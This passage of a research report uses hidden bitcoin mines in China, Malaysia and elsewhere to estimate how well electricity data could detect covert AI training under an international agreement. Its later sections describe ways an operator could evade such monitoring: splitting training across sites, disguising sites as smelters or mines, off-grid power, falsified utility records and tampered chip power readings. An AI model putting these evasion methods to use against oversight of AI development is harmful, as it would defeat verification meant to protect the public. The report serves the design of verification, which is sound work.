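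Hashrate can be converted roughly into power. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) surveyed 49 mining companies, which in mid-2024 had 268 EH/s of hashrate and 7.3 GW of power capacity, or about 27 MW per EH/s. Older machines need more power than newer ones for the same work.

### China's fall to zero and return

China is the best test of what a total can reveal. It was once the world's main centre for bitcoin mining, with 75% of the hashrate in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021, according to CoinDesk's *China's Bitcoin Mining Share Was in Decline Even Before Crackdown* (2021). Then the government banned mining. In Sichuan, a province with many mines, officials told power companies to cut them all off within days. Local governments also had to carry out a "dragnet-style investigation" to find any other mines, according to Hong Kong Free Press'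 *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021). One former miner described working groups coming to check that the machines had gone.

The ban quickly cut the global hashrate, which fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which mapped mining by country, recorded no mining in China in July or August. In October, the Bloomberg report *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world’s #1 Bitcoin miner* (Mathis, 2021) said the crackdown had "effectively eliminated" mining in China.

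The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's next update, *Bitcoin mining* (2022), put China's share of the global hashrate at 22.3% in September 2021, or 30.5 EH/s, which made it the second-largest mining country again. By January 2022, mining in China had grown by about 30% to nearly 40 EH/s, but its share had slipped to 21.1% because the global hashrate had grown faster.

Miners are very unlikely to have built 30.5 EH/s of capacity in September. At 27 MW per EH/s, it would need more than 800 MW, and the older machines of 2021 would have needed more. The Cambridge researchers thought it more likely that many miners had never stopped and had hidden their location during July and August, which could produce a zero on the researchers' map.

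Most miners connect to a mining pool, whose operators can see the IP address of each connection. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* describes how several pools sorted these addresses by country and sent the totals to Cambridge, which assumed that the rest of the network was distributed the same way. These pools handled between 32% and 38% of the world's hashrate, and most were once headquartered in China. The sample could therefore have included too many Chinese miners, or too few if Chinese miners had moved to other pools after China's ban.

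Miners can distort the map by routing their traffic through a server elsewhere, using a virtual private network or a similar service. Suppose the pools in the sample handle 40 EH/s, including 10 from Chinese addresses, so China's estimated share is 25%. If every Chinese miner starts using a server in Germany, China's share falls to zero and Germany's rises by 25 percentage points, though no machine has moved. The map for January 2022 gave Germany 3.1% of the world's mining and Ireland 2.0%, but the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country.

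A distant server slows the connection slightly, which can cost a miner some income, so miners have a reason to choose a nearby one unless they are worried about the authorities. The Cambridge researchers think Chinese miners used foreign servers just after the ban and switched to local ones as they grew more confident. A local server still disguises the mine's position within China. One pool's data placed so much mining in Zhejiang province that the researchers spread it among the other provinces in proportion to their shares.

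The zero was therefore misleading, and the 22% was probably a better estimate, but inspectors can't use either number to locate miners. A low figure for another country could have the same explanation. Iran's recorded hashrate fell from 3.75 to 0.23 EH/s by January 2022, possibly because miners switched off, hid their addresses, or both.

It is harder to say how much mining the ban stopped. The US figures in the same Cambridge data imply a global hashrate of about 149 EH/s in January 2021, before the ban. If it was similar in April, China's 46% share was about 69 EH/s, and the 30.5 EH/s in September was a little under half of that. But many miners had shipped their machines abroad and others had obeyed the ban, so the drop does not measure how much mining inspectors detected.

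### Estimates since 2022

In March 2026, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin Mining Map* still ended at January 2022. The 2025 Cambridge survey collected no data from China. It found that 75.4% of the respondents' mining was in the United States, which the Bloomberg report in The Star mistakenly presented as the US share of mining worldwide. The respondents accounted for only 48% of the global hashrate, so their answers show that the US had at least about 36%. The other 52% could have been anywhere, including China.

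More recent estimates come mainly from Hashrate Index, a data service run by Luxor, which sells services to miners. It combines pool data with information on machine sales and the software miners install, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). Machine sales are useful because miners can't disguise them by rerouting internet traffic. But Hashrate Index doesn't publish how much weight it gives each source, so outsiders can't check its results properly.

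| Period | China's share of hashrate | Approximate hashrate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75% | not given | CoinDesk |
| April 2021 | 46% | not given | CoinDesk |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | 0 EH/s | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 EH/s | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 40 EH/s | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
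| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | 145 EH/s | Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) |
| January 2026 | 11.7% | 125 EH/s | Hashrate Index |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | 115 EH/s | Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* |

Five years after the ban, China appears to have about an eighth of the world's bitcoin mining. At 27 MW per EH/s, that share (115 EH/s) would need about 3.1 GW, though newer machines could reduce this to perhaps 2 GW. Even if the estimate of China's share is twice the true figure, at least 1 GW of mining continues despite the ban.

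Hashrate Index estimates that Malaysia has about 6 EH/s, or roughly 160 MW, including lawful mines. The thefts that Malaysia's utility found between 2020 and August 2025 imply an average of about 200 MW. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different periods and older machines used more power for the same hashrate. But if the utility had missed as much theft as it found, Malaysian miners would have used about 400 MW, which is hard to reconcile with 6 EH/s. Either the utility found most of the stolen power, or Hashrate Index is missing many Malaysian miners. The second is quite plausible, since Malaysian miners have the same reasons as Chinese miners to hide their location.

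### Hidden from officials or tolerated by them?

China's 12% suggests that the authorities there are bad at finding mines only if they were trying to find them. Local officials may have known about the mines and left them alone, in which case the mines' survival is little evidence of the limits of detection.

The Cambridge researchers cite small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity as the main ways miners could stay hidden. A mine with its own power source never appears in a utility's records. Many people in the industry believe the mines are in Xinjiang, a western region with plenty of energy and a sixth of China's land. TheMinerMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reports that suppliers described notable shipments of mining machines to Xinjiang throughout 2025. It also mentions rumours that police there had seized hundreds of thousands of machines, but could not confirm them.

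At this scale, it is hard to believe that the mines escaped notice through concealment alone. If Chinese mines used 2 to 3 GW and each site drew 100 kW, there would be 20,000 to 30,000 sites, each with a larger load than the average Malaysian premises. Fewer sites would each be larger and harder to overlook. Off-grid power would hide them from the grid company, but local officials could still notice the generators, buildings and lorries delivering machines.

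Events in December 2025 give some support to the idea of tolerance. Jack Jianping Kong, who runs the chipmaker Nano Labs, wrote on social media that inspections in Xinjiang had shut down at least 400,000 machines and cut the global hashrate by about 100 EH/s, or 8%, in a day. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, cites several industry sources who confirmed a shutdown, and estimates its size at 1.3 to 1.63 GW. Harper also reports that many miners switched off voluntarily after the authorities began investigating operators who had promoted their mines on social media.

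The numbers don't fit together very well. Harper's estimate is based on Antminer S19s, which each perform about 95 trillion calculations per second, so 400,000 of them would account for only 38 EH/s. A loss of 100 EH/s would require much more powerful machines, or many more of them. An 8% fall in one day is also weak evidence by itself. Blocks appear at random, about 144 a day, so an estimate based on one day's blocks can easily be 8% too high or too low by chance.

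TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) looked at the hashrate that individual pools reported. Two pools that mainly serve North America together lost about 200 EH/s, probably because cold weather led miners in the United States to cut their power use. Pools of Chinese origin fell by about 100 EH/s, but they also have customers in other countries. Most recovered within days, leaving a lasting loss of about 20 EH/s, nearly all at one pool. At 27 MW per EH/s, that is about 540 MW.

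Hashrate Index's estimate for China also fell by 20 EH/s between the fourth quarter of 2025 and January 2026. The estimate had risen by the same amount in the previous quarter, which makes the match less impressive. Philpot attributes China's continued decline to enforcement in Xinjiang. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, China's hashrate fell by 8% while the United States' rose by 7%, which fits his explanation. In the latest quarter, however, the whole network lost 6%, mainly because mining had become less profitable, while China lost only about 4%.

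The quick recovery in December might mean that the shutdown was small. TheEnergyMag suggests that some miners may instead have switched off while inspectors were around and come back when they left. It adds that the authorities seem to have tolerated mining in remote parts of Xinjiang as long as operators kept quiet, and that public boasting may have provoked the inspections. Harper claims that favouritism towards people close to the Communist Party has allowed some mining to continue since 2021. Hashrate Index describes Chinese mines as "underground and semi-tolerated".

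These accounts all come from the mining trade, some from anonymous sources. They also aren't independent, since TheEnergyMag and TheMinerMag published articles from the same consulting company's newsletter. None of them names an official who knew about a mine and ignored it. Still, if social media posts did prompt the inspections, that fits better with officials having looked away than with a thorough search having failed.

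Venezuela's government reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet Philpot estimates that the country's hashrate rose from 5 to 6 EH/s in the following quarter's figures. He quotes a specialist who believes the state runs most of the mining, using power that the national grid can't deliver to customers, while it continues to shut down private miners on the residential grid. If the specialist is right, most of that hashrate doesn't reflect a failure of detection.

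China probably had some mines that officials never found and others that they knew about. The hashrate doesn't distinguish between the two. Grid companies' records would show whether engineers had noticed the loads and whom they had told.

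## What the cases show about finding covert AI training

Covert AI training means training an AI model at a site that its operator hides from a regulator or treaty body. Researchers have estimated how well power data would reveal such a site, but they have had no real cases to check these estimates against. Illegal cryptocurrency mines and grow houses are the nearest practical evidence, but they differ from a hidden AI site in several ways, some of which matter a great deal.

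### Published estimates

The most detailed estimates come from Koopmanschap and Barten (July 2026). They consider sites of three sizes, measured in H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip). For each size, they look at which lawful customers have a similarly high, steady load.

| Hidden site | Load | Lookalike loads | Data centres above this size worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
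| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, cryptocurrency mines, large hospital and university campuses | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores, supermarkets, telephone exchanges | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration, telecoms equipment or round-the-clock work | 10,000 to 30,000 |

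The data centre counts come from a 2023 estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the 10 MW count is probably too low because it leaves out some company-owned and Chinese sites.

A utility would notice a hidden AI site drawing 10 MW but could mistake it for a lawful customer, such as a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The AI site would be much smaller than the average mine.

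Koopmanschap and Barten find no distinguishing power signature at 100 kW. They estimate that the US has millions of comparable businesses, but they base this on building statistics rather than measured loads, and it is probably too high. Two million customers drawing a steady 100 kW would use 200 GW, which is 18 times the peak demand of New York City as given by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centres. Still, even a tenth as many would mean 200,000 similar sites in one country.

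If nobody is trying to hide the site, Koopmanschap and Barten expect power monitoring to work for sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents, to work partly for those with 10,000 or 1,000, and to fail for those with 100. If the operator is hiding the site, they expect it to work only partly for 100,000 and to fail for anything smaller. They also point out that power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation. An operator could avoid the utility by generating its own electricity, perhaps with the kind of reactor that powers warships.

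Aaron Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about power monitoring at large sites in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). For clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, they rate it as very useful for checking on other countries and somewhat useful for a government searching its own territory. They give it no rating for clusters of 1,000 or fewer. The domestic rating may be lower because a government has better tools at home, such as full sales records for AI chips.

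Scher and colleagues rely partly on satellite images, which can show large transmission lines without any help from the utility. But their example is a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips, and the argument is weaker for a 10 MW site, which needs a much smaller connection. They also suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter in case someone has secretly turned one into a data centre, which an inspector could easily recognise from inside.

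Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart are more doubtful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They estimate that a site with 5,000 H100s would draw about 6 MW, similar to 5,500 American homes, and think this is probably too little for power data to be useful in finding it. They recommend tracking the chips from the factory instead, because very few companies can make them.

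A 6 MW load is large for a local utility, and the illegal mines in Samut Sakhon, Thailand, drew only slightly more across seven locations. Scher and Thiergart's "too little" is therefore more convincing as a point about the difficulty of telling the site apart from hundreds of ordinary data centres.

In an early survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) proposed getting grid data through espionage or measuring the grid directly. Inspectors would then use the energy reaching a data centre to estimate how much computing it had done. Wasil and colleagues warned that such rough measurements might reveal only large violations and could be evaded, for example by disguising the energy use.

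These estimates all rest on chip specifications, building statistics and judgement. None has been tested by searching a utility's records for an AI site. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents for reliable detection depends on a single study of satellite images, and that they have little evidence about deliberate concealment.

### Power data from inside a data centre

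Researchers have had better results when they measure power much closer to the machines. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, monitored a rack in a high-performance computing system to recognise the programs running on it. Up to 97% of their identifications of particular programs were correct, and they caught 95% of the cases they were looking for.

A utility's meter gives much less detail because it measures the combined power of every rack, fan and cooling pump on the site. The result from a single rack is therefore weak evidence that a utility could recognise AI training.

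In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues mainly propose using power sensors to help check how much computing has taken place in data centres that inspectors already know about. They think overall power draw might also help distinguish AI development from the everyday use of finished models, but is too coarse to do this reliably.

Chips could also be hidden "in plain sight" in a declared server room, a possibility that *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) raises. Power data would be a poor way to find a small undeclared cluster there. DayOne Nusajaya, a lawful AI data centre in Johor, Malaysia, has 473 MW of power capacity for its computers, according to Epoch AI. Large AI data centres typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. For a site of that size, the difference between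 60% and 80% is about 95 MW, more than nine times the load of 10,000 H100-equivalents.

Inspectors could narrow this margin by recording when each declared chip was working. But the chips' own power readings can be wrong by about 5%, according to Nvidia documentation cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026). If every reading in a data centre with 100,000 chips were 5% too high, the error would hide the electricity used by 5,000 undeclared chips. Random errors would mostly cancel out, so the danger is a consistent error or an operator who tampers with the readings.

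### How hidden AI sites differ from mines and grow houses

The table compares the three kinds of site. The entries for AI are expectations, since there are no known cases to draw on.

| | Mine | Grow house | Covert AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of load | About 84 kW on average in Malaysia, if each ran for a year | 51 kW at one house in Maine | 10,000 kW for 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Electricity | Often stolen | Stolen or paid for | Probably paid for |
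| Likely operator | Private group | Private group | Company or state |
| Cost of splitting up | Low | Higher, because plants need care | High, unless slow connections are good enough |
| Result of missing one site | Lost revenue, fire risk | Lost revenue, fire risk, illegal sales | Possible failure of the agreement |

#### Size

A 10 MW site would be larger than any mine of known load in the earlier cases. The mine in Herakovo, Bulgaria, drew 1.5 to 2 MW, and the Thai warehouses about 1 MW each. The average Malaysian mine was closer to 100 H100-equivalents, the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect power monitoring to fail. Malaysia's utility still found nearly 14,000 such premises, because it was looking for stolen power rather than an unusual type of customer.

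Together, those Malaysian mines drew an average of about 204 MW, enough to power roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents. The largest AI data centre known in November 2026, Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle in Indiana, has about 1,037 MW of power capacity for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That is about five times the power stolen in Malaysia and 104 times the capacity of the hidden 10 MW site.

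Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. While this continues, a hidden 10 MW site can't keep up with the leading lawful developers. Such a site would matter more under an agreement that stopped or limited those developers' training.

#### Stolen or paid-for power

Most of the mines were stealing electricity, which left a gap in the energy balance. A company or government that could afford 10,000 AI chips would have little reason to do the same, because an illegal connection would risk exposing the whole site to save a small part of its cost. At 10 US cents per kWh, a 10 MW site uses about $720,000 of electricity a month, while the chips would cost $300 million at $30,000 each.

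Transformer meters and energy balances don't help when no electricity is stolen. In Kuwait, the closest comparison, miners paid their bills but stood out because their consumption was too high for ordinary houses. An AI developer would stand out in the same way if it called a 10 MW site a furniture warehouse, but not if it called the site a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine.

A lawful cryptocurrency mine may be a particularly good disguise for covert AI training, since both use racks of computers that run day and night and need a lot of cooling. In Sandwell, England, police expected to find a cannabis farm but found a bitcoin mine. Inspectors could similarly mistake an AI training site for a bitcoin mine, at least until they went inside.

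#### Lookalikes and inspections

The number of lookalikes is less of a problem at 10 MW than in household screening. If the only suspects were 1,325 data centres and one of them was hiding illegal training, the base rate would be less than 0.1%, but an international body could feasibly inspect them all. For comparison, Endesa's distribution company in Spain carried out about 428,000 inspections in 2024, although checking a data centre takes far more expertise than checking a meter.

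False alarms also have different consequences. In Sacramento, a false alarm could bring deputies to someone's home, whereas inspectors sent to a smelter by mistake would mainly intrude on a business. Governments might object more strongly. Scher and Thiergart note that some data centres run classified networks, which a country may refuse to open to foreigners.

Inspecting every suspected site quickly becomes impractical as the sites get smaller. Inspectors who could visit ten sites a day would need more than eight years to check 30,000. They would have to choose which ones to visit, and electricity use alone would not distinguish the covert sites from thousands of lawful ones.

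Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining power data with satellite images, which they regard as an independent source of evidence. That is reasonable for a site that resembles a normal building only by accident, but an operator can choose one disguise that works against both. For example, Koopmanschap and Barten consider large cooling towers suspicious on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A converted factory could be big enough for the towers to look normal, and its past as a factory would explain the power use. The two tests would then tend to fail together, as with the heated pool in the household example.

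#### A state that controls the utility

In nearly all the earlier cases, the utility wanted to find the operator because it was losing money, its equipment was overheating, or its government had asked it to help. A utility would also want to find a company that was hiding AI training from its own government. The authorities could order the utility to list every customer above 10 MW, then compare the list with business records.

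A state breaking an international agreement could order its utility to connect a covert training site and either leave it out of the records sent to inspectors or list it under a false use. Scher and colleagues argue that electricity data is less sensitive than other intelligence and therefore easier to share. But inspectors have little reason to trust data supplied by the government they suspect.

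Thailand may already have had a small version of this problem. Four current or former utility officials are accused of taking bribes to protect a network of mines that could have drawn nearly 14 MW. A government could protect an AI site much better.

Foreign inspectors would then need evidence that the utility doesn't control, such as satellite images or information from people who worked on the site. An illegal mine needs hardly any staff, but Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, excluding many people who build and maintain data centres.

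AI training should therefore create more potential informants than mining does. However, a state can choose loyal staff, watch them closely and threaten them, while a landlord with a noisy tenant faces no such pressure. Baker and colleagues also expect AI systems to take over some of the engineering, which could mean fewer people know about a site.

#### Fast links between machines

Mining rigs can work independently, so a miner who spreads them over 100 buildings loses almost no income from the slower connections. Chips used for AI training normally have to exchange results constantly, so developers put them close together to keep the connections fast. Spreading the chips out makes training slower or more expensive.

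The penalty for splitting training across sites has been falling. Google had already trained Gemini models across several data centres by 2024, using its own fast network. In 2025, Baker and colleagues described training over many smaller clusters as increasingly successful. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still listed training over slower connections among the trends that make limits harder to enforce.

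Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that needs 100,000 H100s, split among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. They suggest that a state could accept a 30% higher cost, an illustrative figure, to avoid detection. Each site would still draw about 6 MW, some 70 times the load of the average Malaysian mine. Keeping each site's load as low as that of those mines would mean splitting the run over more than 1,000 buildings, which is much harder than splitting it over 20.

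Splitting training across more sites can even make discovery more likely. If each site has the same 1% monthly chance of being reported as the buildings in the mining example, three months of training at one site carries a 3% chance of at least one report. With 20 sites, the chance is 45%. A miner can lose one building and carry on, but a state may have to explain the whole programme if one site is discovered. Splitting up would make discovery less likely only if each small site were at least 20 times harder to find than the large one.

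Splitting a covert training run across several sites might make it harder to find, because a single site with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 MW and is very conspicuous. But splitting also creates new evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the distinctive traffic between training chips normally stays inside the building, where outsiders can't see it. With 20 sites, some of it has to travel between them. Slower training methods reduce this traffic, but the sites still need shared contracts, cables and technicians, and connections like these have led police from one cryptocurrency mine to the next.

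#### Time and tolerance

A utility can miss many mines and still recover a lot of money from the ones it finds, but an agreement on AI might depend on finding every site. Scher and colleagues believe that a sufficiently advanced AI system could destroy humanity, so their draft treaty has to prevent anyone from building one "even once". Missing one small site would do less damage under an agreement with less extreme aims.

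The stricter standard of finding every site is hard to meet. If five hidden sites exist and monitoring has an independent 90% chance of finding each, it has only a 59% chance of finding all five. The enforcement figures for mining and cannabis don't show a detection rate as high as 90%, because nobody knows how many sites the authorities missed.

The agreement also has to detect covert training quickly. A mine earns money for as long as it runs, so finding it after a year still stops the next year's theft. But once a training run finishes, the operator can copy the model elsewhere and switch off the machines. The time available depends on the agreement's limit, which is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic calculations. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals whose strict limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

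The next table shows how long a site would take to reach each of three possible limits and how much electricity it would use, assuming the chips run at full rated speed and draw 1 kW each.

| Limit | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 100 H100-equivalents | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | 281,000 kWh |
| 10^25 FLOP | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years | 2.8 million kWh |
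| 10^27 FLOP | 3.2 years | 32 years | 320 years | 281 million kWh |

Chips rarely reach their rated speed. At 40% of that speed, every figure in the table would be two and a half times as high. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would then take about 700,000 kWh, slightly less than the average Malaysian mine stole (734,000 kWh). A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days.

Under the strictest limit, a utility that reviewed monthly totals might not notice the load until the training was over. The Johor mines had run for about a month before police arrived, and the Samut Sakhon mines for more than a year. Their operators would have had plenty of time to exceed 10^24 FLOP if they had been running AI chips that drew the same amount of power.

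A limit of 10^27 FLOP is much easier to enforce with grid data. To reach it within 90 days, a developer would need about 130,000 H100-equivalents and 130 MW, even with every chip running at full speed. Few utilities could overlook that much power, and satellite images might reveal the site before it was finished.

Inspectors also have more time than the table suggests, because a developer has to arrange the building, chips, cooling and grid connection before training can start. A utility may learn of a 10 MW project months before it supplies any power. Reviewing applications for new connections could be more useful than waiting for suspicious meter readings, but it would not reveal a developer who took over a smelter or mine that already had the connection.

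### Grid data does find hidden loads

Electricity use helped the authorities find many of the cryptocurrency mines hidden in Kuwaiti houses, Thai warehouses and nearly 14,000 Malaysian premises, even though operators sometimes bypassed the meter. A 10 MW AI site would draw more than 100 times as much power as the average Malaysian mine, so at first glance it should be easier to find.

Much of this success, however, depended on theft or on a large load in a place where nobody expected one. A hidden AI site could pay for its power and occupy an industrial building. The utility's knowledge of its large customers would still be useful. Endeavour Energy in Australia, for example, already looks individually at every site above 10 MW, so it doesn't need software to produce a list of suspects. If a utility cooperated, inspectors could start from a list of its large customers and find out what each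 one really does.

This supports using grid data against a company that is hiding from its own government, but gives much weaker support for using it against a foreign state. It applies mainly to sites of around 10 MW or more, since the lists get much longer below that.

### Large totals survive in small pieces

Some of the same evidence supports a more pessimistic view. Malaysian miners drew 204 MW even though the utility was looking for them, and at least 1 GW of bitcoin mining probably continues in China despite the ban. If AI developers could split up training as easily as miners split up mining, hidden sites could add up to a very large amount of computing power.

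They can't do so nearly as easily at present. The Malaysian total also includes only premises that the utility eventually found, although many ran for a long time first. And mining machines have never been subject to a control system like the one proposed for AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced.

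A million H100s would draw about 1 GW, similar to the lower estimate for Chinese mining. Most of the untraced chips probably belong to ordinary businesses, so this figure is closer to an upper limit on hidden AI computing than an estimate of it. It is also less reliable than bitcoin's hashrate, because AI training produces no comparable public record.

China's cryptocurrency mining is harder for someone optimistic about detection to dismiss. If local officials tolerated the mines, the case is weak evidence about the limits of detection. But it is then a closer match for a state that protects its own AI site, because in both cases the people with the best data have chosen not to act on it.

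Technical progress is likely to make small sites more worrying. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates from around 2024 that each year chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given AI capability to about a third. If both trends continued, a training run that needs 10 MW today would need about 2.1 MW in a year and 0.43 MW in two years. Inspectors would then have to distinguish it from hotels and supermarkets that use similar amounts of power.
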